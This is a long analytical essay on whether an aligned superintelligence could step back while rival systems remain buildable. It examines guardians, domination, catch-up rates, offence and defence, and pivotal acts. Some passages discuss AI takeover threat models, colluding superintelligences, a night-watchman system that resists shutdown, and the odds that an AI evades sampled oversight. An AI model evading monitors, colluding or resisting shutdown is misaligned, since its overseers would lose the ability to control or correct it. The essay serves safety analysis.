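# Can an aligned superintelligence step back while rival superintelligences can still be built?

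## What is the dilemma, and when does it arise?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking that matters. Nobody has built one, and most writing about superintelligence concerns how to make it safe. A few writers suppose that someone builds a safe one and ask what it should do with its power while other groups can still build their own.

Suppose a laboratory completes the first superintelligence, and it turns out as its makers hoped. It cares how people's lives go, does not want to run them, and would hand every decision back if nothing else were at stake. It also knows that several other laboratories are a few months behind, that some have skimped on safety to catch up, and that it cannot be sure what they produce will be safe. If it withdraws, there may be nothing to stop the next system. If it stays to stop the other laboratories, it has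 to remain stronger than all of them, and people then live under a power they could not remove.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) adds to the definition of superintelligence that it could bring about revolutionary technical and economic advances in far less time than such changes take now. The paper takes the arrival of superintelligence as a premise, and the dilemma depends on the same premise. A system is aligned if it reliably tries to do what is good for people or what they want. These aims can differ. If people voted to dismantle the system, one that serves their wishes would accept the vote, but one that serves their good might judge it a mistake. A rival is another superintelligence that the first one does not control, whether it already exists or could still be built. A guardian is a superintelligence that keeps enough power to stop rivals,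 whether or not it does anything else.

The word "singleton" covers more. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that no one else could threaten or thwart. The machine need not behave like a government. Bostrom imagines one that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and that people hardly notice from day to day. A guardian needs the power to defeat threats, at least those from other AI systems, but it is unclear whether it could have that power without a singleton's other powers. A system able to halt any laboratory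 on Earth could probably also set taxes, even if it never does.

Bostrom calls the lead that would put one system in this position a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) quotes his definition, a level of advantage "sufficient to enable complete world domination". Takahashi defines it more strictly, as having an effective countermeasure to every move one's opponents could make. A small lead in computing power helps little by that standard, because if predicting a situation with n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, doubling an agent's computing power lets it handle only one more variable. Takahashi infers that an agent would need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else to be secure. This inference is rough, since not every prediction problem is that hard. He also allows that a temporary lead can become permanent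 if its holder uses the time before others catch up to secure resources or better technology.

Whether and when the first superintelligence faces this dilemma depends on how far behind the other laboratories are. It would have almost nothing to decide if they were an hour behind, and it could put off the decision for a long time if they were fifty years behind. If they are months behind, its actions in that time may determine whether any later system can challenge it.

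### Four degrees of stepping back

Stepping back means giving up power over human affairs, and a superintelligence could do so by degrees.

The superintelligence could stop governing. People would then make the laws, run the economy and settle their own disputes, while the system continued to watch for rivals and kept the means to stop them. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes roughly this kind of artificial superintelligence (ASI). The night watchman would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism and leave ordinary crime to states. It would either block training runs that might produce a comparable system or audit the results, and it would resist any attempt to shut it down except through procedures agreed at its creation. At this stage people lose little protection against rivals, but they lose help with their own slower mistakes, such as the competition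 between states and companies that keeps producing rival projects.

The guardian could stop monitoring for rivals while keeping the means to stop them. A laboratory that hid its work could then finish a system before the guardian learned of it, and the guardian would face a working rival instead of an unfinished training run.

A superintelligence could give up the means to intervene. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, proposed something close to this in 2015, before the company was founded. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he called for regulation requiring the first superhuman system to detect others under development, take no action against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world. He added that nobody knew how to implement such rules. Under a design like this, people would lose enforcement and also deterrence, since a laboratory has little to fear from a system that can only report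 it. The reports would be useful only to the extent that people could act on them. Altman's system would keep watching after it had given up intervening, so a superintelligence need not go through these degrees of stepping back in a fixed order.

Finally, it could shut down. A system without tools can still advise people, and might be able to build new tools in an emergency. After a shutdown, people lose both the advice and the chance of rescue, unless someone has kept a copy, notices the danger in time and is willing to restart the system.

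### The argument, premise by premise

The case against stepping back has four premises:

1. Once one superintelligence exists, other groups can build rivals to it.
2. A single bad rival could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover.
3. People alone, with their laws, inspectors and armies, could not reliably stop such a rival.
4. Only a system that keeps more power than any rival could stop it.

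It follows that if the first superintelligence gives up its superior power, it leaves humanity exposed to the next one. The other horn needs one more premise:

5. Whoever keeps that much power holds everyone else at its sufferance.

So if the superintelligence keeps its power, people are safe from rivals and live by its leave.

The belief that other groups can build rivals rests largely on how technology has spread in the past. Takahashi assumes that inventions become common property after a time and that temporary imbalances of power even out. The first superintelligence might prevent this, since, as Bostrom points out, an agency with a decisive lead could use it to keep others from catching up. The premise is therefore best read as describing what happens if the first system does nothing.

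Bostrom and colleagues give two reasons why even a single bad rival could be dangerous. Superintelligent research could uncover a means of destroying humanity that is cheap and easy to build once invented. And developers who race to be first have a motive to cut safety research and refuse delays for testing. A rival could be dangerous even if it faithfully served its owners. *A night-watchman ASI* argues that the period would be frightening even if the alignment problem were fully solved, because widely available systems would let small groups attempt bioterrorism, and closely held ones might drive a losing state to start a nuclear war before its enemy gained a decisive advantage. None of these arguments establishes how likely a rival is to be harmful, and if the next system were almost certain to be harmless, withdrawal might be a reasonable gamble.

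The evidence that people could not cope alone is weaker. Bostrom and colleagues write that containing a cheap doomsday device could require extreme and novel forms of global agreement, surveillance and restraint. That makes failure plausible but does not show that people would fail. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest favouring paths of development that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, for use if global coordination is about to break down. They present this as one option among others, including the gradual improvement of international institutions, so the "only" in the fourth premise claims more than they do.

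The word "keeps" in that premise also need not mean "keeps permanently". A system might need superior power only long enough for one large intervention, which writers on AI safety call a pivotal act, or for a fixed term, as in Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny". Either would shorten the time that people depend on its restraint.

### Living at another's sufferance

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described both sides of the problem to a journalist for Life magazine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) raised the obvious remedy of unplugging a machine that got out of hand. Minsky answered that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is like cutting off its food supply. He added that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI, so an America with its system switched off would be at their mercy. But he also said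 that if the computers got control, people might never get it back: "We would survive at their sufferance." With luck, he said, the machines might keep people as pets.

Minsky's forecast was poor (he expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years), and his case differs from the present one because the rival he had in mind was a hostile state with its own computers. Darrach introduces the remark about sufferance with a misaligned machine, one that ranks its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. But people live on sufferance whenever they survive because a stronger party chooses to let them, whether that party is cruel or kind.

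The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why the position might be objectionable even under a kind power. He writes within a "republican" theory of freedom, which his *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* traces from the Roman republic to the revolutions of seventeenth-century England and eighteenth-century America and France. Under his 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices open to the other. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes this definition and applies it to superintelligence.

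The ability to interfere is enough for domination. A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave, and still has reason to watch the master's mood. Pettit continues to explain domination in terms of interference, which he treats as the more basic notion. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the agent that interferes may be an individual or a collective.

Interference is "arbitrary" here when it depends only on the will of the interfering party, so that nothing forces that party to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. Pettit holds that a decision can avoid being arbitrary if people are able to contest it more or less effectively. This is how he reconciles freedom with democratic law, which constantly interferes with citizens but which they can challenge and change.

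A guardian could interfere in nearly anything, and as superintelligence is usually conceived, nobody could effectively contest its decisions. By Pettit's definition, it would dominate people however gently it behaved. Sparrow draws that conclusion about friendly superintelligence in general.

Under this definition, a partial withdrawal changes little. A guardian that has stopped governing, and even stopped watching, still dominates people because it can interfere whenever it likes. Its domination ends when it loses the means to intervene, but people then lose its protection too.

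Some philosophers doubt that the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* objects that Pettit's idea either covers far too many cases or turns back into a theory about actual interference. A passer-by who could rob a stranger has the ability to interfere, but it seems odd to call him the stranger's master. The example is weaker as a reason to deny that a guardian would be a master, because a guardian's superiority would be lasting and would extend to everyone at once.

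### Why alignment does not settle the matter

An aligned superintelligence that cares about people has a reason to protect them and a reason to leave them free. It would estimate the risks better than humans can, but a better estimate would not settle how much freedom people should give up for a given amount of safety.

If the system is aligned with what people want, it has to choose between those who would accept a permanent guardian to avoid any chance of extinction and those who would take the risk. Either way, it imposes one group's choice on the rest, because a guardian or an extinction would affect everyone. If it is aligned with what is good for people, whether it should step back depends on whether self-government is part of their good or only a means to it, and philosophers have not settled that.

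Alignment is also a property of one system, so the first laboratory's success does not make the next laboratory's system safe. The first superintelligence could publish the method that made it aligned. This might greatly help builders who want a safe system but don't know how to make one, but it would not stop a builder who wants a weapon.

### Assumptions that would remove the dilemma

The dilemma disappears if no dangerous rival is possible. In what Takahashi calls the upper-bound scenario, machines designed by humans never reach human-level ability. There would then be no rival, but also no guardian that could step back. Bostrom mentions another possibility, in which a first superintelligence exists but all sufficiently advanced minds come to accept the same basic values. If those values were good, the next system would be no more dangerous than the first. He offers no evidence that this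 convergence will happen, and a superintelligence with a few months to decide would need evidence before relying on it.

The dilemma also disappears if defence is easy enough that systems of modest power can hold off a strong attacker. In Takahashi's ecosystem scenario, which comes close to this, machines stop improving before any of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, and many interdependent systems coexist. No rival could then take over the world, and nobody would need a supreme guardian. People would still not be fully in control, because Takahashi expects them to depend on these systems as they now depend on the internet and the power grid, which are too important to shut down. The dilemma may remain in his multipolar scenario, where treaties or other human arrangements hold the leading systems back, because one of them could still break away.

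People might also be able to protect themselves, as several plans for the period before superintelligence assume. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, from 2023, called for coordination among the leading developers, possibly through a joint project set up by major governments. Another plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, resembles nuclear deterrence. Zvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* describes the theory as one in which states would detect and deter one another's attempts to develop superintelligence. Both plans were made for a world in which nobody has succeeded yet. Once the first superintelligence had stepped back, inspectors would be dealing with groups that knew one could be built. But the inspectors might also have far better instruments, if the departing system had left them some.

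The second horn is also open to challenge, because power is arbitrary in Pettit's sense only if people cannot control it. Bostrom allows for a singleton whose inhabitants, or their elected representatives, decide its goals. The night watchman's duties could be amended, and a consensus of the world's major powers could retire it. If people could dismiss a guardian, it might stay without dominating them. But a guardian strong enough to stop every rival would also be strong enough to ignore its dismissal. People who could dismiss it only if it chose to comply would still seem to live largely at its sufferance.

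## Would stopping a rival really take a dominant superintelligence?

The case against stepping back rests on the assumptions that other groups could soon build a rival and that only a stronger system could stop it. Some evidence from 2026 helps in estimating how soon they could build one. There is mostly argument about what it takes to stop a rival, and people who have thought about it for years disagree.

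### How far behind are the followers?

Nobody can measure how long a second superintelligence would take to follow the first, so the closest substitute is how far other AI models trail today's leading ones. Most of the data concern open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model) anyone can download. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall the model or control who uses it.

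Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. For each day between 1 January and 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. This test is lenient toward open models, because they only had to score higher in 5% of the resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

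The true gap may be larger still. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. It also notes that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, objects that Epoch's index relies on simple test set-ups and leaves out the coding tools that developers train their models to use, though it is unclear whether this favours open or closed models.

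Cyberattack skills matter more here than average ability, since a rival might use them to escape control or disable its opponents. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on two open models in 2026. On 70 short tasks, the stronger model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured open models lagging closed ones by six to ten months.

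AISI warns against projecting this forward. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, and the results cannot be used to predict whether open models will do the same. Later measurements partly support the warning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open model trailed by six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint British and American evaluation in which a newer open model beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American systems. These groups used different tests, so their figures do not form a trend, but they agree that the lag is measured in months.

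A superintelligence deciding whether to withdraw would also have to consider the second-best laboratory, which may be much closer behind than any open model. In the table used for Epoch's May result, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159, and models from Google, Anthropic and Meta score between 155 and 157, with overlapping margins of error. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points. So the lag of open models is better read as an estimate of when nearly anyone with hardware could have a comparable system, though one or two competitors might have one sooner.

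### The falling cost of catching up

A group with less computing power can catch up if the amount of computation needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. Better algorithms and training data reduce that amount, but researchers disagree widely about how quickly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats a 2024 estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3, but from the falling price of running models rather than the cost of training them. The highest of the recent central estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. Depending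 on how the lines are averaged, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and finds error bars from 1.1 to 300 a year. Its own guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

How long a follower has to wait depends heavily on which figure is right. Suppose it can afford a hundredth of the compute that the first laboratory used, and its budget never grows. If the requirement falls by a factor of k each year, the follower has to wait ln(100)/ln(k) years. That is a little over four years if k is 3, two years if k is 10, and less than fourteen months if k is 60, but 48 years if k is 1.1.

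The estimates are so uncertain partly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and partly because the statistical models rely on doubtful assumptions, such as that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that small followers benefit as much as the averages suggest. It attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more at larger scales, so a group training a small model would get only part of the benefit. In the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older network at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. But the paper extrapolates from small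 experiments across five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of recent models, and the pattern might easily change over that range.

### Why these trends may not carry over

The measurements describe companies run by people, and a superintelligence might change the race in several ways.

The leading laboratory's AI could do AI research itself. If it made research ten times as fast, a laboratory four months behind would lack what used to be 40 months' worth of progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how such an "intelligence explosion" could quickly give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. That depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easy enough to find to keep the process going. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that some estimates of this effect are above the level needed and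 others are below it, and that a shortage of compute might stall the process even if the effect is large enough.

Followers also rely on the leader's papers, and they can train their own models on its outputs, a technique known as distillation. In one early case, distillation preserved 97% of a model's abilities with about 3% of the original training compute. A superintelligence that published nothing and answered no questions from outsiders would deprive followers of this help, and they might fall further behind than open models are now.

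Theft would have the opposite effect. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who stole the weights of the first superintelligence would catch up at once and could then try to retrain it for other purposes. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived for reasons like this.

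Even a long lead doesn't make a permanent withdrawal safe. A follower that is always four months behind never catches a leader that keeps improving, but if the leader stops, the follower draws level in about four months, or whatever the lag turns out to be.

### From a delay to a yearly risk

The danger after a withdrawal would not come from a single follower on a single date. Groups would keep trying for as long as the technology existed. A convenient way to describe this is a hazard rate, h, the chance per year that someone builds a dangerous rival and nobody stops it. If h stays constant, the chance of getting through T years is

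exp(−hT).

To see why, we can divide each year into n equal slices. The chance of surviving one slice is about 1 − h/n, so the chance of surviving all nT slices is about (1 − h/n)^(nT), which approaches exp(−hT) as n grows.

Over 50 years, a hazard rate of 5% a year leaves about an 8% chance of getting through, compared with about 61% at 1% a year and 95% at 0.1% a year. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured h for superintelligence, but they show how a small risk accumulates if it is permanent. A risk of 0.1% a year, which looks tolerable over one lifetime, leaves only a 61% chance over 500 years.

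The hazard rate can change over time. Suppose it starts at 5% a year and falls continuously, halving every five years as defences improve. The total hazard over all future time is then about 0.36, so the chance of surviving indefinitely is exp(−0.36), or about 70%. A constant risk of 0.1% a year starts fifty times lower, but the chance of survival drops below 70% after about 360 years. Whether a superintelligence can safely retire for good therefore depends less on the risk in the first year than on whether the risk keeps falling towards zero. Cheaper training raises the risk because more groups can afford to try to build a rival.

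The hazard rate h is roughly the number of attempts per year, times the share that would produce something dangerous, times the share of those that nobody stops in time. With ten attempts a year, if one in ten is dangerous and one in twenty of the dangerous ones gets through, h is 5%. With two attempts a year, if one in twenty is dangerous and one in a hundred of the dangerous ones gets through, h is 0.1%. A guardian that blocks rivals can therefore lower the risk, but so can better safety methods, fewer projects and stronger defences. Each year there is also some chance that the guardian itself makes a terrible mistake or drifts from its purpose, and keeping it makes people safer only if that chance is smaller than the risk it removes.

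### Does attack beat defence?

How many dangerous systems get through depends on whether a defender of modest power can stop an AI that is trying to take over or destroy the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks people underestimate how much power it takes to stop rivals. In a passage quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), he argues that preventing every other group from building a catastrophic AI means doing something drastic to the world, and that any AI able to do this is so powerful that we could not count on weakness to keep it safe. His example of a sufficient act is destroying all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He thinks milder measures, such as having an AI argue for caution on social media, might do some good but would not stop a careless company six months later. Stopping one company would still leave an open-source group free to cause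 the same disaster the following year.

The pessimistic case doesn't depend on misaligned AI. Suppose alignment is solved only in the sense that each system obeys its owner, and many owners have systems that can improve themselves. Any owner could order a system to hide, build self-replicating factories underground or far from Earth, and keep improving until it finds an attack that works. Each owner knows the others can do the same. If whoever strikes first wins, the owners are in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. Nuclear deterrence is similar and has held so far, but it involves only nine nuclear-armed states, and a hidden factory gives less warning than a missile silo.

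In this scenario the attack comes late, after a period of secret preparation. In his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steven Byrnes worries more about an early attack, in which an AI that cares nothing for people strikes before societies have hardened their networks, most dangerously by setting off a nuclear war. The AI would have an advantage because it can accept almost any damage, while the defenders still need food, power and breathable air.

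Attack does seem to have the advantage in some fields. A new pathogen has to get past defences only once, while defenders have to protect a whole population. Software is another example. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so the fixes revealed weaknesses that attackers could still exploit. Delivering fixes sooner would remove much of this advantage, so it may be temporary.

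Attack may well beat defence in biology, but it is less clear that it does in other fields. Rendall and colleagues describe a fear that advanced AI could cancel a country's nuclear deterrent by finding its missile submarines or building a perfect missile shield. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Still, an advantage for attackers in just one field could be enough to create an extinction risk.

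Attack can be easy even if a restrained, lasting defence takes much more power. This partly answers another objection to the pessimistic case, that it contradicts itself. If the first to strike wins, the first aligned superintelligence could strike first too, disabling every rival project without an enormous lead. If it couldn't, that suggests an attacker would also find it hard to win. But the aligned system has a harder job, because it has to disable the projects without killing people or provoking a nuclear war and then keep new ones from starting, while an attacker that doesn't mind destruction has to succeed only once.

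### The case for many small defences

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, rejects the search for one decisive act. He thinks aligned AI systems can lower the risk step by step, through measures that don't each have to be sufficient. They can speed up alignment research and demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned systems are. They can also use up what he calls "free energy", the unused opportunities a rogue AI would need to grow explosively. For instance, if other AI systems have already repaired insecure computers, a rogue AI cannot copy itself onto them. If those systems have also made the easy profits in financial markets, the rogue AI has to find money elsewhere.

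This works best if AI improves gradually. Each new rogue system would then face defenders that were nearly as capable, in a world where earlier systems had already taken the easy opportunities. If one system became far more capable than all others within days, it could find opportunities that the defenders had never noticed, and measures that add a little safety each month would be too slow. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is about which kind of progress to expect.

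Christiano has also examined a more general reason for optimism, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that people with aligned AI could use any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, with results in proportion to their resources. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, divided into 99 equal groups with equally capable AI systems. Each group can copy the unaligned AI's strategy, so by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as that AI. Together, people should keep about 99% of the influence.

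The symmetry depends on a fixed total of influence, so that one side's gain is always the other's loss. It fails if the unaligned AI has little to lose and can destroy, or credibly threaten to destroy, what people value. It also fails if making a system aligned makes it slower or weaker, because the 99 groups could then copy the strategy but would carry it out less effectively. People may also not want to copy a strategy of seizing resources as fast as possible, because it would force them to spend their future on an arms race.

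Even in the favourable version of the strategy-stealing argument, the 99 groups are safe because their AI systems remain as capable as the rogue one and keep competing with it. If all the aligned systems stepped back, the unaligned AI would have no equal. The argument supports replacing one supreme guardian with many active AI defenders, but it gives no reason to think that people would be safe with none.

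Critch suggests something between a single guardian and a whole economy of defenders. His main point is that many institutions together could make a change that would be dangerous for one laboratory to plan alone. He gives the simplified example of an "AI immune system", which he doesn't claim would be adequate. Companies and states would make the internet, including satellites and household devices, much more secure. They would also install a network of electromagnetic-pulse devices that could physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. Different countries and firms would build different parts at different times, so nobody would need to take over the world to create the system.

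Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds gentle only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to a country that refused, and how people could be sure that whoever controlled the weapons would stay friendly. One reader argued that designers can already make some systems almost impossible to hack by using special-purpose hardware that cannot run outside code. Another answered that a detector of rogue AI was unlikely to be that simple, because it would have to interpret large amounts of data from around the world and receive regular updates as AI changed. It would therefore be a complex general computer with weaknesses of its own. A superintelligent rival would not need to fight the pulse emitters if it could keep the detector silent until it had moved to shielded machines. False alarms would also be dangerous, especially if the suspicious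 computer were in another country.

These objections show that detection is the hardest part of a distributed defence, but not that such a defence must fail. Once detection depends on AI as capable as the rival, people are relying on a superintelligence again, and spreading the emitters among many owners makes only a limited difference.

### Does it take a superintelligent agent to stop one?

Much of this dispute assumes that only a superintelligent agent could keep another from being able to take over the world. An agent is a system that pursues goals by planning and acting, unlike a tool that only answers questions. The assumption is plausible because a superintelligence could find strategies that nobody else would think of. People could see some of these strategies once they were under way, but others might look harmless until it was too late to respond, and human vigilance would do little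 to stop those.

Checking only a fraction of an AI's actions might achieve little. Suppose overseers check one in every thousand actions and recognise every bad one they check. If the AI needs five bad actions to escape, it has a 99.5% chance of taking all five unseen. If it needs a thousand, the overseers will probably check at least one, but the AI could still win by acting faster than they can respond. More capable overseers would help with both problems, so most plans for controlling a superintelligence rely on other AI systems as overseers.

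But stopping a rival might not take a dominant superintelligence. People might use superhuman tools, such as programs that find security holes or design vaccines, without giving any system goals and freedom to act. Such tools could make the world so hard to attack that even a superintelligence would have no reliable way to gain power. People with weaker AI might also be able to stop a system only slightly better than human experts, although that would be little reason to expect them to stop a much stronger one operating freely in the world.

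The premise also concerns a rival that already exists. Before that, the rival is a training run in a data centre, where the operators can be arrested or the power cut off. Barnett notes that a few factories make almost all advanced AI chips and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Finding and halting a training run there might take good inspectors and government backing, but not a superintelligence. He argues that preventing dangerous training would be much easier than containing a finished model, because a model can run on small clusters and no one can prove that every copy is gone.

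This weakens the fourth premise of the original argument, that only a system more powerful than any rival could stop it. A guardian that catches every project early needs to monitor widely and have some way to interrupt work. It would need the power to defeat a mature superintelligence only in case it missed a project. Catching every project gets harder as training gets cheaper. If a dangerous system ever needed only a single consumer chip, which Barnett mentions as an extreme case, inspecting data centres would no longer help, and a guardian would have to either watch nearly every computer or be able to fight whatever emerged. Whether people could run such inspections without a guardian is a separate question from whether the task requires superintelligence.

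### Could several superintelligences check one another?

Even if only superintelligent agents can stop a superintelligent agent, people might avoid having a single master by relying on several such agents, which would watch each other and together stop newcomers. Such a group has advantages over a lone guardian. Suppose each of five systems has a 10% chance of being secretly willing to join a takeover. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five are willing is 1 in 100,000. One member could also retire without leaving people unprotected, because four would remain.

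The chances would probably not be independent. The systems might come from the same training method or from copies of the same stolen weights, and would then all have the same flaws. In the extreme case, the probability stays at 10% however many systems there are. Systems with different flaws might also find it worthwhile to cooperate at people's expense.

To stop a strong newcomer, the group's members have to share information and act together, which means they could also act together against people. On Pettit's account, a collective can dominate people just as an individual can, so the group would be a joint guardian. If the members could not coordinate, people would have less to fear from the group, but a newcomer could grow while the members argued about what to do.

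The arrangement could still leave people freer if it made some kinds of joint action much easier than others. For instance, the members might have standing permission to halt an unauthorised training run but need unanimous consent for anything that affected human government. If different populations controlled different members, a proposal to rule everyone would have to get past all of those populations and their systems, whereas stopping a common threat would serve them all. Dividing power this way, as a constitution does, protects people better than a single ruler's promise. But the rules restrain the systems only as long as at least one strong member prefers keeping them to sharing in a takeover, and people would have no way to enforce that preference. The group also could not retire together while rivals remained possible, since that would leave the same opening as a lone guardian's withdrawal.

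## Could it act once and then shut down?

A guardian that cannot retire while rivals remain possible might still be able to shut down after one large action, if that action changed the world so much that nobody needed a guardian anymore. Most of the writing on such "pivotal acts" comes from Yudkowsky and people around MIRI, who were asking what a laboratory should do with a powerful AI that it could barely control while careless competitors were close behind. A benevolent superintelligence that wants to withdraw starts from an easier position, but it also has to produce an effect that lasts after it is gone.

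### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky introduced the term "pivotal act" on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves it for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Until late 2021 the term also covered disasters, such as an AI killing everyone. An editor then narrowed it, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to good events that settle a win or make one far more likely. The editor had found the old usage confusing because destroying the world seems much easier than saving it, so a question like "how hard is a pivotal act?" had two very different answers.

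The definition is strict because Yudkowsky feared that researchers would otherwise stretch the term to cover any safe and publishable project with some distant bearing on AI. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace, which stands for a superintelligence, turns up. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. A card that raised the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised it from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but would not count. A cure for cancer would not count either, because it would leave the deck unchanged.

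Many people stretched the term "pivotal act" anyway. *"Pivotal Acts" Means Something Specific* says discussion of the idea took off only after 2020, and suggests that most people picked up the meaning from context without reading the definition. They often use the term to mean stopping every competing AI project. By Arbital's definition, an act can be pivotal without doing that. It can greatly improve the odds and still leave some dangers, which someone then has to guard against or accept.

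### The appeal of a limited task

A system meant to do one job might need to understand much less of what people value than a system meant to run the world well, which would need to understand nearly all of it. Builders of the single-job system could also leave out abilities that the job didn't require. According to Arbital, the central question about limited AI is which act would be large enough to matter but narrow enough to make the AI that performs it much safer to build.

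Such an act is hard to find. It is easy to build a perfectly safe AI that is useless for the purpose. Arbital's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Most tasks that would change the world's prospects seem to need general intelligence, and a system with general intelligence can also do many other things. Yudkowsky set a correspondingly low standard for success in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe. He would accept a powerful AI that completed one such task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

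An aligned superintelligence would not need a narrow task to make it safe, but one might still appeal to it because, unlike governing the world, a narrow task can be finished. This assumes the superintelligence would stop when it finished, and designing it to do so is a separate problem.

### Following one act through time

The best-known example is Yudkowsky's idea of destroying all GPUs. He has said he chose it because it is unrealistic. Any real pivotal act would sound outrageous, so he prefers to discuss one that nobody should attempt. When people object, he can reassure them that nobody would attempt it, because it would take machines operating safely all over the Earth's surface. He considers that a much harder alignment problem than the easiest pivotal act he can think of. The example is still useful for showing what happens after an act is over.

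Suppose the superintelligence destroys the chips, harms nobody, and shuts down. People would still know how to make chips, and they would have strong reasons to make more, since hospitals, banks and armies use them too. In an online discussion in 2021, a reader asked whether destroying every chip factory would count as pivotal. Yudkowsky said it would not, because the world a generation later would be different but not obviously better. By then, people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would let them build a dangerous AI with the older hardware they still had.

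The reader objected that ten years could matter a great deal. If catastrophe were otherwise six months to two years away, a ten-year delay would give researchers 5 to 20 times as long to work on alignment. The objection is a good one if researchers can use the time. In the earlier illustration, a yearly risk that started at 5% and halved every five years left about a 70% chance of surviving indefinitely. If an act removed the risk for ten years and defences kept improving during that time, the risk would return at 1.25% a year, and the chance of surviving would rise to about 91%. But if people can improve their defences only by working with advanced AI, they would learn little while the chips were gone. The risk would then return at 5% a year, and the chance of surviving would still be about 70%.

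The delay might even leave people worse off. Another commenter pointed out that every government would see the team behind such an act as an enemy. If the team's AI had shut down, the team would have no protection, and countries would rebuild their chip factories and be more hostile than before. A defender of pivotal acts agreed that destroying the chips would not be enough, because something would also have to stop people from making new ones.

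The same test applies to any single act. Suppose a group tries again to build a superintelligence some years after the shutdown. If nothing stops the group, the act was a delay. If people can stop the group, or can show it how to build safely, the act gave people a solution. If a machine stops the group, the act left an enforcement mechanism running.

Losing the knowledge or materials needed to build a rival superintelligence would only delay new attempts, though possibly for a very long time, unless something kept people from relearning how. People worked out how to build computers once and could do it again.

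### Handing people a solution

Some of Arbital's examples don't involve interfering with competitors. In one, an AI's builders have barred it from modelling human minds in any detail, but it can still build microscopic machines. It uses them to make a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, a process known as uploading. It then uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. If the nearest competitor is four months behind, the researchers have more than 3,000 years of thinking time to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. The AI could shut down once the uploaded researchers were running, as long as their computers kept working.

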